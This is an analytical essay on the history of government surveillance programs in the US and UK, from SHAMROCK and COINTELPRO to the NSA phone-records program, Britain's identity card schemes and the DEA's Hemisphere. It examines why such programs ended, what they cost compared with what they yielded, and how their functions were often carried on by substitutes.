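| SHAMROCK (NSA and its Army predecessors, from 1945) | Copied international telegrams that cable companies handed over | Analysts reviewed about 150,000 messages a month near the end | May 1975 |
| MINARET (NSA, from the 1960s) | Searched intercepted messages for names on a watch list | About 1,650 Americans and 3,900 reports between 1967 and 1973 | Autumn 1973 |
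| COINTELPRO (FBI, from 1956) | Secretly disrupted political groups | 2,370 operations | April 1971 |

Under SHAMROCK, RCA Global, ITT World Communications and Western Union International gave the government copies of telegrams entering, leaving or crossing the United States, first on paper and film and later on magnetic tape. Under MINARET, computers searched this traffic for names supplied by the FBI, the CIA and other agencies. The NSA distributed the resulting reports without identifying itself as their source. Documents declassified in 2013 showed that the names included Martin Luther King, Muhammad Ali and Senator Church himself.

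Under COINTELPRO, the FBI collected information about members of the Communist Party, civil rights groups, the Ku Klux Klan and the anti-war movement and used it to break up their organisations. Agents sent anonymous letters to members' wives and husbands, tried to get people sacked and spread false rumours that members were informers.

Two of these programs, COINTELPRO and MINARET, had ended before the committee existed. In March 1971 burglars stole files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed copies to newspapers and members of Congress. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover ended COINTELPRO seven weeks later because he feared further exposure, although he left agents free to propose similar operations case by case. MINARET ended for legal reasons. The Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups on security grounds, and in October 1973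 Attorney General Elliot Richardson told the NSA that he could not approve more requests of this kind. Only SHAMROCK ended while the committee was at work. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger stopped it when, by the NSA's account, it was producing little of value and its secrecy was at risk.

Fear of exposure, then, helped end programs whose closure people usually credit to exposure itself. This is a point in favour of a free press and of burglars who act on conscience, but it also means that the agencies chose when and on what terms each program closed. The committee helped turn public anger into rules that would bind the agencies afterwards.

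### What became of the reforms

Attorney General Edward Levi issued the first of these rules in 1976. His guidelines allowed a full domestic security investigation only when the FBI had specific facts suggesting that a person or group was or might be involved in violence that broke federal law. The number of such investigations fell from more than 21,000 in mid-1973 to fewer than 5,000 when the guidelines took effect, and six months later it was about 600. Most of the fall came before the guidelines, as the FBI responded to scandal, Hoover's death in 1972 and new leadership. But the guidelines cut the remaining investigations by almost nine tenths, which those earlier causes alone are unlikely to have done so quickly.

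An Attorney General could rewrite the guidelines without asking Congress, and several did. The 1983 version lowered the standard to a "reasonable indication" of a crime. After the September 11 attacks, John Ashcroft let agents attend public events and search the internet for signs of terrorism without any lead. In 2008 Michael Mukasey created the assessment, a new category of investigation that required an authorised purpose but no factual evidence of wrongdoing, and in which agents could use informants and follow people. FBI figures show about 11,700 assessments of people and groups in the first four months, of which about 430 led to fuller investigations.

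The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 was harder to undo because it was a statute. It required the government to get an order from the new surveillance court before wiretapping someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes, and the judge had to find probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. The central rule held, so far as anyone knows, for 23 years. In October 2001, President Bush authorised Stellarwind, which secretly bypassed the court. The Patriot Act relaxed the test for an order that same month, so that foreign intelligence had to be only "a significant purpose" of the surveillance rather than the purpose. Section 702 loosened the rules again in 2008.

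Congress has kept some of the limits it set in 1978 and added to them. The 2008 law that created Section 702 also required a court order for targeting an American overseas, which previously needed only the Attorney General's approval. An agency that wants to wiretap an American at home for intelligence purposes still needs a judge's approval, a rule that did not exist when the NSA was searching telegrams for Martin Luther King's name.

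New York City's reform began in May 1971, when a jury acquitted thirteen Black Panthers after a trial that showed how thoroughly undercover police had infiltrated the group. Days later the lawyer Barbara Handschu and other activists sued the New York Police Department over its political intelligence unit, the Red Squad. The parties did not reach a final settlement until 1985. It allowed the police to investigate political activity only if they had specific information about a crime and approval from a three-member panel that included one civilian.

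In 2002 the police asked the judge, Charles Haight, to relax the settlement, arguing that it stopped them from detecting terrorist plots early. He agreed in 2003 and replaced its rules with ones modelled on Ashcroft's, which removed the panel's power to approve investigations in advance. In 2011 the Associated Press revealed that police officers had been mapping Muslim neighbourhoods and eavesdropping in cafes and mosques. A police commander testified the following year that the mapping unit had not produced any lead that started a terrorism investigation. The department closed the unit in April 2014, three months after Bill de Blasio, who had criticised the surveillance, became mayor.

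Because the Handschu case was still open, the lawyers who had brought it could return to the same judge. In 2017 Haight approved new terms that put a civilian lawyer on the police committee that reviews these investigations and gave that lawyer the right to report violations to him. New York's rules are now tighter than in 2003 but still looser than in 1985.

These three reforms suggest that a rule lasts longer if more people have to agree to change it. The Levi guidelines, which one official could rewrite, lasted seven years. The Handschu settlement, which needed a judge's consent to change, lasted 18, and the surveillance law, which only Congress could change, lasted 23. But these are only three cases, and the September 11 attacks explain the timing of two of the changes. The President started Stellarwind without waiting for Congress to change the law. A future attack could prompt changes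 to any set of rules, including those that have survived so far.

### Britain's identity cards

Britain has introduced or planned identity cards four times and given them up each time, which makes it easier to compare causes. The Institute for Government's *Digital ID cards* describes the earlier rounds. The state introduced cards during the First World War, abolished them in 1919, and reintroduced them in September 1939 to help with conscription, security and rationing. People put up with them while the purpose was clear, but the police went on demanding them after the war. In 1950 a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his card. The court convicted him without punishing him, and the Lord Chief Justice criticised the police for using an emergency law this way. A Conservative government took office in October 1951 and abolished the cards in February 1952.

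Tony Blair's Labour government revived the idea of identity cards in 2002 and passed the Identity Cards Act in 2006. Ministers wanted the cards to help combat illegal working, terrorism and fraud, and to help with access to public services. They planned to make registration compulsory after a further vote in Parliament, but retreated when the scheme met resistance. An attempt to start with airport workers in Manchester collapsed, and in 2009 the Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, said that British citizens would not have to carry or hold a card. The scheme continued until the 2010 general election.

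Both parties in Britain's new coalition had promised to scrap the identity card scheme on grounds of privacy and expense. The Conservative manifesto called Labour's approach to privacy "intrusive, ineffective and enormously expensive". But the Home Office expected cancellation to save only about £86 million over four years, when the government was spending around £700 billion a year. The register was still almost empty when the Home Office destroyed it in 2011, and the state kept issuing biometric residence permits to foreign nationals, who could not vote the government out. The coalition did close one working system, ContactPoint, a database of England's 11 million children that some teachers and social workers had begun to use.

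Labour returned to identity documents in September 2025, when the Prime Minister, Sir Keir Starmer, announced that workers would need a digital ID to prove their right to work. Nearly three million people signed a petition against it. Campaigners feared that the ID would become a tool of surveillance, and the civil liberties group Liberty objected to a single identifier that could link a person's records across the state. On 13 January 2026 the government dropped the requirement, leaving workers other ways to prove their right to work. By then, according to the New Statesman (2026), public support had fallen sharply. Starmer insisted that right-to-work checks would still be digital and mandatory, as Full Fact's *Digital ID* (2026) noted the next day.

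The voluntary version lasted six more months. Ministers presented it as an easier way to use public services and began a consultation in March. According to Global Government Forum's *MPs urge UK government to rebuild trust following digital ID launch ‘fiasco’*, the cross-party Home Affairs Committee called the original announcement "rushed, poorly thought through" in May. On 18 July Andy Burnham, who had become Labour leader the day before and was about to replace Starmer as Prime Minister, said he would drop the plan. Reuters' *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme* (2026) reported that his spokesperson said the time and money would go to needs such as the cost of living.

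Cost explains little of this, even though it was the official reason. Starmer's government carried on after the Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, published an estimate in November 2025 of about £1.8 billion over three years. There was also no allocated money to redirect, because ministers had never funded the plan in their spending review, as Heloise Dunlop and Rutter pointed out in *Andy Burnham’s ID card surprise is very unsurprising*. The government had spent only about £15 million by July, according to insiders cited in PoliticsHome's *Confusion In Whitehall Over Burnham Plan To Scrap Digital ID* (2026). The projected cost may still have made the plan easier to attack.

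Outrage explains the January retreat much better than the July cancellation. By January, the Prime Minister and the forecast cost had not changed, but the petition had grown, the polls had turned and many Labour MPs were warning him that voters would not accept compulsion. By July, the government had already dropped compulsion, which had eased some of the opposition parties' concerns and met the demands of people who feared being forced to register.

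The change of leader led to the plan's cancellation in July. Burnham had been a junior minister for identity cards in the 2000s, and within days of Starmer's announcement he had warned that the plan could take a great deal of time and come to nothing. He could also present cancelling it as a fresh start, whereas Starmer would have been admitting a personal mistake. The Conservatives in 1952, the coalition in 2010 and de Blasio in 2014 had the same advantage. Public anger gives a rival a reason to promise to end a program, and a change of office-holder removes the person who would be most embarrassed by ending it.

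A change of leader is not enough to end a surveillance program without public pressure or a prior commitment. Barack Obama criticised his predecessor's surveillance as a candidate, but as President he kept the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which few voters knew about until the disclosures of 2013 made it a scandal.

The capability Burnham cancelled was also very small. His spokesperson told PoliticsHome that the scheme was still at the consultation stage, and Dunlop and Rutter wrote that technical work had not started. About 60 officials were working on it. Governments find it easiest to abandon a system before anyone relies on it, so public opposition has the best chance of success then. It would have been much harder for the same opposition to stop an identity system that banks, employers and hospitals used every day.

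Other parts of the state's identity system continued. Employers must still check that new staff may work in Britain, AFP's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026) reported, and hundreds of private firms sell identity checks. The National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity* (2026) counted more than 13 million users of GOV.UK One Login, a single account for government services that dates from 2021. The government is still developing a digital wallet for official documents. One Login does not by itself connect a person's tax, health and benefit records, because departments hold them under different reference numbers and often in incompatible formats. Opponents of the digital identity plan kept the state from adding the common identifier that Liberty feared, but a later government could propose one again without repealing any law.

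## What happens when a program costs more than it yields?

Opponents stopped Britain's digital identity plan before it had collected anything, so nobody could measure its results. But the NSA's collection of Americans' phone records ran long enough for outsiders to compare its cost with its yield. It existed in two versions between 2001 and 2019, and both achieved very little. Congress ended the bulk version after a leak made it a scandal, and the NSA gave up the narrower replacement on its own initiative.

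### Searching in hops

From late 2001, phone companies gave the NSA records of their customers' calls under the Stellarwind program. The records were metadata, showing which number had called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. In 2006 the government moved this collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The surveillance court accepted that everyone's records were relevant, because the NSA could find a terrorist's unknown contacts only by searching all the records. The companies sent new records every day, and the NSA kept them for five years.

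Analysts searched the records by "contact chaining". An analyst began with a seed, a phone number that the agency reasonably suspected of links to a terrorist group. A computer listed every number that had been in contact with the seed, the first hop. The second hop added those numbers' contacts, and until 2014 a third hop added the contacts of the second-hop numbers. The table shows how fast the list grows if each phone has 75 contacts and no two phones share any.

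| Stage | New numbers | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1 | 1 |
| First hop | 75 | 76 |
| Second hop | 5,625 | 5,701 |
| Third hop | 421,875 | 427,576 |

In 2012 the NSA searched from about 300 seed numbers. If each number had 75 contacts, three hops from those seeds would reach more than 120 million numbers. The real total must have been lower, because friends and relatives share contacts, but one call to a bank's helpline could connect a seed to thousands of strangers.

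### The Snowden disclosures and the 2014 report

The Associated Press reported in 2015 that some NSA officials had proposed ending the bulk collection before the public knew about it, because they thought it cost too much for what it achieved. The proposal had not reached the agency's director when the *Guardian* revealed the program on 5 June 2013, using a secret court order to the phone company Verizon from the documents Edward Snowden had copied. The NSA defended the program for the next two years.

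A group of senators from both parties asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to investigate the program. In January 2014 the board concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not provide an adequate legal basis for it. The section covered records relevant to an investigation, and the majority did not accept that every American's call records could meet that test. The majority also pointed out that the section let the FBI, not the NSA, obtain records.

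The board's majority found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had changed the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. It also found no case in which they had led directly to the discovery of an unknown plot, according to passages reproduced by Free Government Information, a site run by librarians. The closest to a success was the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver convicted of sending $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab, but the board thought the FBI might well have found him without the program.

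Two members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented. They thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable and that a program could be useful without stopping a plot, for example by showing that an attacker had no accomplices in the country. All five members agreed that the program was constitutional under existing precedent. In 1979 the Supreme Court had held that callers can't expect privacy in the numbers they dial, since they give those numbers to the phone company.

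The board recommended ending the program, but the NSA kept collecting for another 22 months. In early 2014, President Obama limited searches to two hops and had the court approve each seed, but he left it to Congress to end bulk collection. In May 2015, a federal appeals court ruled the collection illegal in an ACLU lawsuit. Congress passed the USA Freedom Act in June, and bulk collection under Section 215 stopped on 28 November 2015.

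The NSA did not delete the old records then, because people suing over the program needed them as evidence. Under the court-approved rules in *Minimization Procedures Applicable to the Retention of Bulk Metadata*, analysts lost access at once, but technicians could use the data for three more months to check that the new system worked. The government had to destroy the records once the lawsuits no longer required them, but it could keep intelligence reports it had already sent out.

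### The narrower program

The USA Freedom Act banned bulk collection under Section 215 but preserved contact chaining. The law's sponsors allowed chaining in order to win the intelligence agencies' support, according to *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*, by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Adam Klein, who became chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2018, told the Senate that the new power reached two degrees of separation from a court-approved phone number.

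Under the new law, the companies kept the records. The government had to convince the surveillance court that a particular number had a link to international terrorism. The companies then gave the NSA that number's call records. The NSA picked out the contacts and sent their numbers back to the companies, which returned the contacts' call records.

The program still collected a very large number of records. PCLOB counted 94 court orders between 2016 and 2018, covering 93 targets. The number of targets fell sharply in 2018 without a similar drop in the number of records.

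| Year | Targets | Records received | Records per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 42 | 151 million | 3.6 million |
| 2017 | 40 | 534 million | 13.4 million |
| 2018 | 11 | 434 million | 39.5 million |

The 2018 records came from 14 orders, an average of 31 million records per order. Each call counts as a separate record and the totals include duplicates, so these figures do not mean that the NSA was examining hundreds of millions of people. But even a suspect with many contacts could not produce tens of millions of records from ordinary phones. High-volume numbers, such as those of large businesses, probably account for much of the total.

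### What $100 million bought

The board published its evaluation of the narrower program in February 2020. The program had cost at least $100 million and produced 15 intelligence reports, most of them charts of a suspect's contacts. One report followed a machete attack at a restaurant in Columbus, Ohio, in February 2016, and two followed the mass shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando that June. The rest covered people with suspected terrorist ties, including a suspected recruiter for Islamic State.

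The FBI reviewed its files to see what it had learned from the 15 reports. Eleven repeated information it already held, and two contained information it had obtained by other legal means, such as subpoenas. Only the other two contained anything new. According to Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*, one led the FBI to vet a person, after which it took no further action. The other contained new information about a phone number that the authorities already knew, and the FBI opened a foreign intelligence investigation.

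| Result | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence reports | 15 | $6.7 million |
| Reports with information new to the FBI | 2 | $50 million |
| Investigations opened | 1 | $100 million |

These are minimum costs, because $100 million is a minimum. They are also averages that treat every report as equally valuable, which is crude, since a single report that stopped a massacre would justify the whole sum. But the NSA uses the number of reports to judge a program, and it told the board that 15 was extremely low. It would have expected thousands or tens of thousands from a program of similar length and cost. At 10,000 reports, the average cost would have been $10,000. Over the same period, Section 702 contributed to 12,474 reports containing information about Americans, and to others that the board did not count.

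The program produced poor results for several reasons. Phone records missed contacts that people made through other channels, so the NSA did not expect them to show a suspect's whole network. The FBI could already get a suspect's direct contacts with a subpoena, and it could get the contacts of those contacts, known as the second hop, through further court orders. The program's particular advantage was delivering the second hop quickly. Analysts also distrusted the data and were reluctant to rely on it alone.

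The NSA used the program anyway. The board had the impression that the agency felt it had to use every available power, in case the phone records revealed a plot it would otherwise miss. This is what the blame model predicts, since a useless search takes an analyst only a little time. Nobody seems to have recorded at the time whether the reports helped. Neither the NSA nor the FBI knew of any feedback on them when they were new, and the FBI gave the board the results of its review only in June 2019, after the program had stopped.

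### Bad data and the decision to stop

The errors came from the way the program worked. In 2018 the NSA found that companies had sent it records it had no legal authority to receive. Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the trade publication FCW that such mistakes multiply. If a company wrongly lists a number among a suspect's contacts, the NSA also asks the companies for all of that number's call records, and so collects records of people with no connection to the suspect.

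The NSA could not separate the call records it was authorized to collect from those it was not, so in May 2018 it began deleting every record it had collected under the USA Freedom Act since 2015. More errors appeared later that year, and the agency suspended the program in early 2019 and deleted its remaining records.

Much of the burden of these problems fell on the NSA, which had to pay the companies, trace each error, report it to the court and delete the results. Bulk collection had been easier for the agency to run, although it intruded on far more people. By moving the records to the companies, Congress made the program more burdensome for the NSA, which had the power to end it and did so in a little over three years. The 2020 evaluation cannot have caused that decision, because the board published it a year later, but it gave Congress a reason not to bring the program back.

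The government still wanted to keep the legal power. In August 2019 Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that the NSA had suspended the program and deleted the data, but asked it to renew the power permanently. He argued that terrorists' habits and technology might change. In 2012 DHS had made much the same case for keeping the dormant NSEERS framework.

Congress extended the call-records power for three months, to 15 March 2020, in a short-term spending measure. The House then passed a bill to repeal it and renew other parts of Section 215. The House, the Senate and President Trump never agreed on a final version, and the power lapsed. They disagreed mainly about other matters, including the FBI's errors in wiretapping a former Trump campaign adviser. Because the program had a poor record, few members of Congress were prepared to fight for it.

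### Could a better program have worked?

The five board members largely agreed on what the program had achieved but drew different lessons from it. In *Statement of Board Members Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze*, the two members concluded that "the game is not worth the candle", but thought a well-designed metadata program could succeed without some of the limits in the USA Freedom Act. They also warned against swinging between aggressive surveillance after an attack and timidity once criticism begins.

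The earlier history counts against part of their argument. The bulk program had few of the Act's limits. It covered nearly everyone, went back five years and allowed three hops for most of the time it ran, yet the 2014 majority could not find a case in which it had made a difference. Removing the limits on phone records would therefore probably not have helped much. A program that also covered messaging apps might have found more, since the NSA blamed some of the weak results on contacts that phone records missed. The agency had also collected email records in bulk until 2011. No public evaluation has tested a modern program that combines all these sources, and such a program would intrude on far more of people's lives than the collection of phone records did.

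Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, the board's two Democrats, questioned whether the board should spend its limited time on a constitutional analysis, given that the NSA had suspended the program and the surveillance court had supervised it. The majority replied that Congress was considering whether to renew the power, that some of the facts were still secret and that the courts might never rule on the question. It found the program constitutional, largely because the Supreme Court had in 2018 reaffirmed its 1979 decision on dialled numbers.

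### Quiet Skies

The official reasons for ending the Transportation Security Administration's Quiet Skies program in 2025 were similar, but there is much less public evidence. Under the program, federal air marshals followed airline passengers who the TSA thought deserved extra scrutiny. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem closed the program on 5 June, saying that it had never stopped a terrorist. According to The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program*, her department put the cost at $200 million a year and accused the previous administration of using the program against political opponents.

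If the reported cost is right, Quiet Skies cost as much in six months as the narrower phone-records program did in total. But the only known source for the figure is DHS, and the House Oversight Committee (2025) repeated it in a letter seeking documents about the program. If the figure includes the air marshals' wages, the closure saved money only to the extent that the TSA cut jobs or found better work for them.

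The claim that Quiet Skies never stopped an attack is plausible, but it is a weak test of the program because attacks on aircraft are so rare that even a good program might never stop one, and nobody can count the attackers it deterred. In 2020 the department's inspector general made the more useful criticism that the TSA had not set goals or measures that could show whether the program worked. The agency kept running the program for almost five more years.

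Politics explains the timing better than cost does. In 2024 air marshals disclosed that the TSA was monitoring Tulsi Gabbard, a former Democratic congresswoman who had become a critic of the Biden administration. By June 2025 she was President Trump's Director of National Intelligence. Empower Oversight (2025), which represents whistleblowers, attributed the closure to the marshals' repeated disclosures since 2018 and to the new administration. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, denied that the program had been political. In *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics* (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2025), he accused Noem of lying and of using her department for political ends herself.

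It seems most likely that the program was useless but ended because of a grievance. But without a public evaluation, a voter who distrusts Noem has little reason to believe her account of the program's value. The TSA also kept much of the underlying capability, since it still checks passengers against government watch lists and air marshals still fly undercover.

### Who will do the next evaluation?

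NSA and FBI officials briefed the board's members for its 2020 evaluation, and its staff read 14 of the 15 classified reports. In January 2025, Felten and LeBlanc, who were still on the board, received emails asking them to resign. President Trump then dismissed them and Sharon Bradford Franklin, the third Democrat, without stating a cause. The dismissals left the board without a quorum, according to Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States*.

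Felten and LeBlanc sued, and Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported that Judge Reggie Walton declared their dismissals void in May 2025. The government appealed, and the D.C. Circuit kept them off the board in the meantime. Felten and LeBlanc had argued that without them the board could not do the work Congress had given it. The D.C. Circuit (2025) answered that the Supreme Court had kept dismissed officials out of another agency despite similar arguments. The full court refused to reconsider in July, as Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* records.

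In October the court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the President's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The Supreme Court has since allowed presidents to remove members of independent agencies without cause, according to Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026). Felten and LeBlanc are therefore unlikely to return. Their appeal was still pending on 13 November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to side with them.

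The board still publishes staff reports, but they lack much of what made its earlier evaluations convincing. In 2014 the two dissenters published their objections, so readers could judge both sides. In 2020 Bamzai and Nitze were open to a broader metadata program and still thought this one a waste of money, so it was hard to attribute the finding to a dislike of surveillance. Future members will also know that a president who dislikes their conclusions can probably fire them.

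In an earlier gap, PCLOB lacked a quorum from early 2017 until October 2018, and it did not have all five members again until 2019. In 2017 and 2018 the NSA received 968 million of the 1.1 billion call records it collected between 2016 and 2018. A board with a quorum might have asked what the FBI was getting from those records while the program was still running.

Inspectors general can still evaluate programs, as they did with NSEERS and Quiet Skies. But each works mainly within one department or agency, and evaluating the phone-records program required comparing the NSA's reports with the FBI's files. President Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025.

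## When a program is closed, does its work continue elsewhere?

When the NSA gave up its phone-records program in 2019, the FBI could still get a suspect's contacts through subpoenas and court orders, so the government lost speed more than information. Substitution goes further, because the government replaces the closed program with another that does much the same work under a different name, law, agency or supplier. In four American cases since 2003, what survived ranged from a few research tools to nearly everything the agency had wanted from the old program.

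### Total Information Awareness, 2003

In January 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's experimental research, set up an Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser. A jury convicted Poindexter in 1990 over the secret sale of arms to Iran, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. His office planned a prototype called Total Information Awareness (TIA), which would search payment, travel, communications and other records for patterns that might reveal a terrorist plot.

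TIA was both a single system and a collection of separate projects. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* counted 16 research efforts with a combined budget request of $137.5 million for 2003, of which only $10 million was for joining them together. Most of the money was therefore for components that would still be useful without the combined system. DARPA was already testing some of them at an Army centre in Virginia, using information about Americans that intelligence agencies could lawfully hold.

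The name Total Information Awareness (TIA) badly harmed the project, and changing "Total" to "Terrorism" in 2003 did not help much. That September, House and Senate negotiators agreed to stop funding TIA and abolish Poindexter's office. But IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* reported that the same law let eight of the office's projects continue elsewhere in DARPA. DARPA had requested $51.2 million for them in 2004, about 30 percent of its request for the office. Five dealt with translating and analysing language, two with war games and one with early warning of biological attacks. The Congressional Research Service had classed the biological project as data mining and noted that it raised privacy concerns. But the other seven were language and war-gaming tools, so the survival of the eight is only weak evidence that the search for terrorists in Americans' records continued.

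In a less visible but more important provision, Congress allowed work on "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" to continue in the National Foreign Intelligence Program, the classified joint budget of the CIA, the NSA and other intelligence agencies. It also barred the agencies from using those tools inside the United States. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of TIA's main components had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity, a research office at NSA headquarters. The prototype for combining data and software was now called "Basketball", and Genoa II, a set of tools to help analysts anticipate attacks, was now called "Topsail".

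Former officials said the transfer of TIA's work to the classified budget left out its privacy research, according to a *Slate* article excerpted by the digital rights group EFF. Researchers had been developing software to hide people's names from analysts until the analysts had authority to see them, and to log searches. The officials had reason to regret the closure and to blame Congress for its side effects. Still, their account is plausible, because people running a secret program have no public critics to reassure and so have less use for privacy research.

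Congress had some success. TIA never became a working system that searched the whole population's purchases and journeys, and the ban on domestic use limited the agencies as long as they obeyed it. Only research survived, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it the NSA later used.

### Email metadata, 2011

The NSA's bulk collection of email metadata, which showed who had emailed whom, began under Stellarwind. In 2004 the government moved the collection under an order from the surveillance court. Edgar (2015), in *Bulk NSA Internet Program Shows the Complete Incoherence of Surveillance Law*, argues that the legal theory behind all the court's later approvals of bulk collection came from this program.

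The court's supervision became troublesome for the NSA. In an opinion declassified in 2013, Judge John Bates found that nearly every record the program had generated contained some data the NSA had no permission to collect. He let the collection continue under new conditions, but the NSA closed the program in 2011. The government said only that it was no longer valuable enough to keep.

A better explanation came out four years later, when the *New York Times* reporter Charlie Savage obtained a report by the NSA's inspector general under the freedom of information law. The report listed two other legal sources of the same kind of data. One was Section 702, which covers foreigners' emails, including those they exchange with Americans. The other was bulk collection abroad.

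Collection abroad can replace collection at home because an email between two people in Ohio may cross a foreign cable, or the email company may keep a copy in an overseas data centre. If the NSA copies the data there without intentionally targeting an American, most of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act does not apply, and executive branch lawyers, rather than judges, review the program. The NSA had long barred its analysts from using Americans' data gathered this way, but it changed that rule in November 2010 and closed the domestic program the next year.

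Edgar, a former privacy official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, and on the White House national security staff, concluded that the NSA could get all the internet metadata it needed from abroad. He thought domestic collection was "no longer worth the effort", partly because of the court's restrictions. The inspector general's document does not measure how much the foreign and domestic sources overlap, and some emails between Americans probably never left the country. But the NSA was in the best position to know what it would lose, and it gave up the domestic source voluntarily.

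The official explanation was therefore true but misleading. The program had lost its value because the NSA had rewritten an internal rule and could now use a substitute. The closure also reduced oversight, since the court had supervised the old collection but did not supervise the collection abroad. Strict rules on one source of data give an agency a reason to prefer another source with looser rules, so legislators who tighten the rules on one source may end up with less control.

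### The DEA's call records and Hemisphere, 2013

Attorney General William Barr approved a bulk telephone program at the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) in 1992, almost a decade before the NSA had one. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas* (2019) explains that the DEA used administrative subpoenas, which don't require a judge's approval, to demand records of all calls from the United States to countries it associated with drugs. The governing statute covers records "relevant or material" to a drug investigation, but the DEA also searched the data on behalf of other agencies in cases with no apparent connection to drugs.

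Government lawyers had doubts for years. In 1999 the FBI's general counsel called the collection legally defensible but "founded on uncertain legal ground". The DEA's acting head then asked a subordinate for a memorandum to counter that view, and the memorandum omitted important court decisions that went against its position. To protect the program's secrecy, the DEA also chose not to sue phone companies that refused to cooperate, so no court had occasion to rule on the subpoenas.

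The Justice Department ordered the DEA to suspend the collection on 5 August 2013, two months after the first Snowden disclosures. The inspector general found no document giving the reason and inferred that legal doubts and the controversy over the NSA both played a part. Seven weeks later the DEA asked permission to start again. In March 2014 the department's Office of Legal Counsel sent it more than 30 questions. The DEA answered some in July but said it would need a couple of months to work out the meaning of "relevant or material", words it had relied on for more than twenty years. The DEA never restarted the program, and the Justice Department later said it had deleted the records. The public learned of the collection in January 2015 from a court filing in the prosecution of a man accused of breaking the trade embargo on Iran.

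In 2014 the DEA introduced a replacement. It now combines requests from many investigations into one periodic subpoena, and the phone company searches its own records for the listed numbers. The DEA then produces much the same analysis as before. This made a large difference to people not under suspicion, because the DEA no longer holds records of their calls. But the controls on naming a target were weak. Investigators chose a reason from a drop-down menu and typically added a single sentence, and auditors mainly checked that they had selected a menu item on each form.

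The DEA also had Hemisphere, a service that AT&T had provided since 2007. AT&T keeps records of billions of calls, including calls by other companies' customers that pass through its switches, and the government paid it to search them. According to The Intercept's *DEA Insiders Warned About Legality of Phone Tracking Program*, investigators could get results in hours instead of months, along with the contacts of a target's contacts. AT&T also sold "advanced" analysis, which apparently could locate phones and identify the new phone of someone who had discarded an old one. The White House drug policy office funded Hemisphere through regional anti-drug bodies. Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of surveillance, said this arrangement let the program avoid a mandatory privacy review.

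Hemisphere was six years old when the bulk collection stopped, so it was not created as a replacement. It also included domestic calls, while the DEA's database held records of international calls from several companies. But the DEA was already a major customer of Hemisphere, a private database it could use to answer many of the same questions, so losing its own database mattered less.

The history of Hemisphere came out slowly. The *New York Times* revealed the service in September 2013. In a 2019 report, the inspector general called it "Program C" and blacked out most of the details. The Washington Examiner's *DEA surveillance program shows why Congress may 'go slow' on FISA renewal* (2024) drew on a fuller copy the newspaper had obtained. On 11 March 2025 the inspector general published a version with much of the Hemisphere material restored, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector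 General's page for *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas* (2025). The Intercept found four internal legal warnings in that version. A DEA supervisor asked for assurance that the service was lawful in 2007, its first year, and a senior agent reported "major concerns" in 2008. The FBI stopped its own staff from using Hemisphere in August 2010 and later let them use it again with limits. A DEA lawyer concluded in a draft analysis, written in 2012 and 2013, that the service was lawful, but the agency never finished the analysis.

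Public exposure did not end Hemisphere. Wyden wrote to the Attorney General in November 2023 that it had continued, with interruptions, under the name "Data Analytical Services". In September 2024, eleven years after the newspaper reports, the Biden administration told his office that it had stopped funding the service. AT&T keeps the records for its own business, so a later administration may need only to resume funding to restart Hemisphere.

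Starting in 2008, the DEA also searched its bulk purchase records for drug traffickers, and this program ended much more completely. Field offices complained that the lists of buyers were too long to use efficiently, or ignored the lists. The DEA stopped issuing subpoenas for the records in 2013, after the inspector general began asking questions, and the program was still inactive in 2019, when both telephone programs were running. Agencies seem to replace programs that their staff use, so the lack of a replacement is a fair sign that a program was not very useful.

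### Buying what a warrant would cover

Sometimes agencies lose a legal shortcut and find another way around the same obstacle. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court considered how the FBI had investigated a series of robberies in Michigan and Ohio. Agents had obtained 127 days of records from phone companies, with nearly 13,000 location points, showing which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had used. Their court order required only reasonable grounds to think the records were relevant, while a warrant requires probable cause, which is harder to show.

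The government relied on the 1979 decision about dialled numbers, but the Court voted five to four not to extend it to records of a phone's movements. The majority reasoned that a phone goes wherever its owner goes, so its records can reveal visits to a doctor or a political meeting, even years later and for someone nobody suspected at the time. Customers also don't really choose to share their location, because the network records it whenever the phone is on. The Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of these records.

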